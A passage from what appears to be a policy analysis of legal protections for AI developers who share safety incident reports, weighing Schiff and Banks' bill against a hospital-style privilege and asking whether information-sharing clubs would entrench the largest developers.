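| Schiff and Banks' bill | Protects qualifying exchanges | No protection for incident reports | No protection |
| A law like the one for hospitals | No protection by itself | Protects the analysis but not the logs | The victim can sue but can't use the analysis |

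The hospital model could deny a victim the developer's analysis, which the victim may need to understand thousands of pages of logs. A developer could also try to hide ordinary business records by sending them to the safety organisation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring developers to preserve the logs and by protecting only documents written for the safety organisation.

### Would cooperation entrench the largest developers?

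The companies asking for legal protection also have the most to gain from keeping competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned whether the companies are sincere in seeking more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

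These criticisms are mostly about coordinated slowdowns, which could directly protect the leaders' position. But a club that only shares information could also favour its members. If six developers hear about a weakness months before everyone else, their products will be safer and outsiders may look careless. If membership requires $2 million a year in legal and security work, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $20 million. The planned standards body raises the same concern.

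The reply is that small developers lose more when companies don't share safety data, because they have fewer staff looking for flaws, and that unclear law also hurts them more. a16z (2026), an investment firm that backs start-ups, told the agencies that smaller companies may abandon lawful collaborations because they can't afford an investigation, even one that would clear them. Schiff and Banks' bill would protect any two private organisations that met its conditions, whatever their size.

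That is a good argument for clear rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the large developers will admit anyone else. Lawmakers could protect a sharing club only if it has open membership criteria, charges fees that rise with revenue and promptly warns the public once publication is safe. In the example, a small developer outside the club could then learn about the internal service from the public warning and block it too, without knowing the model's name or paying to join.
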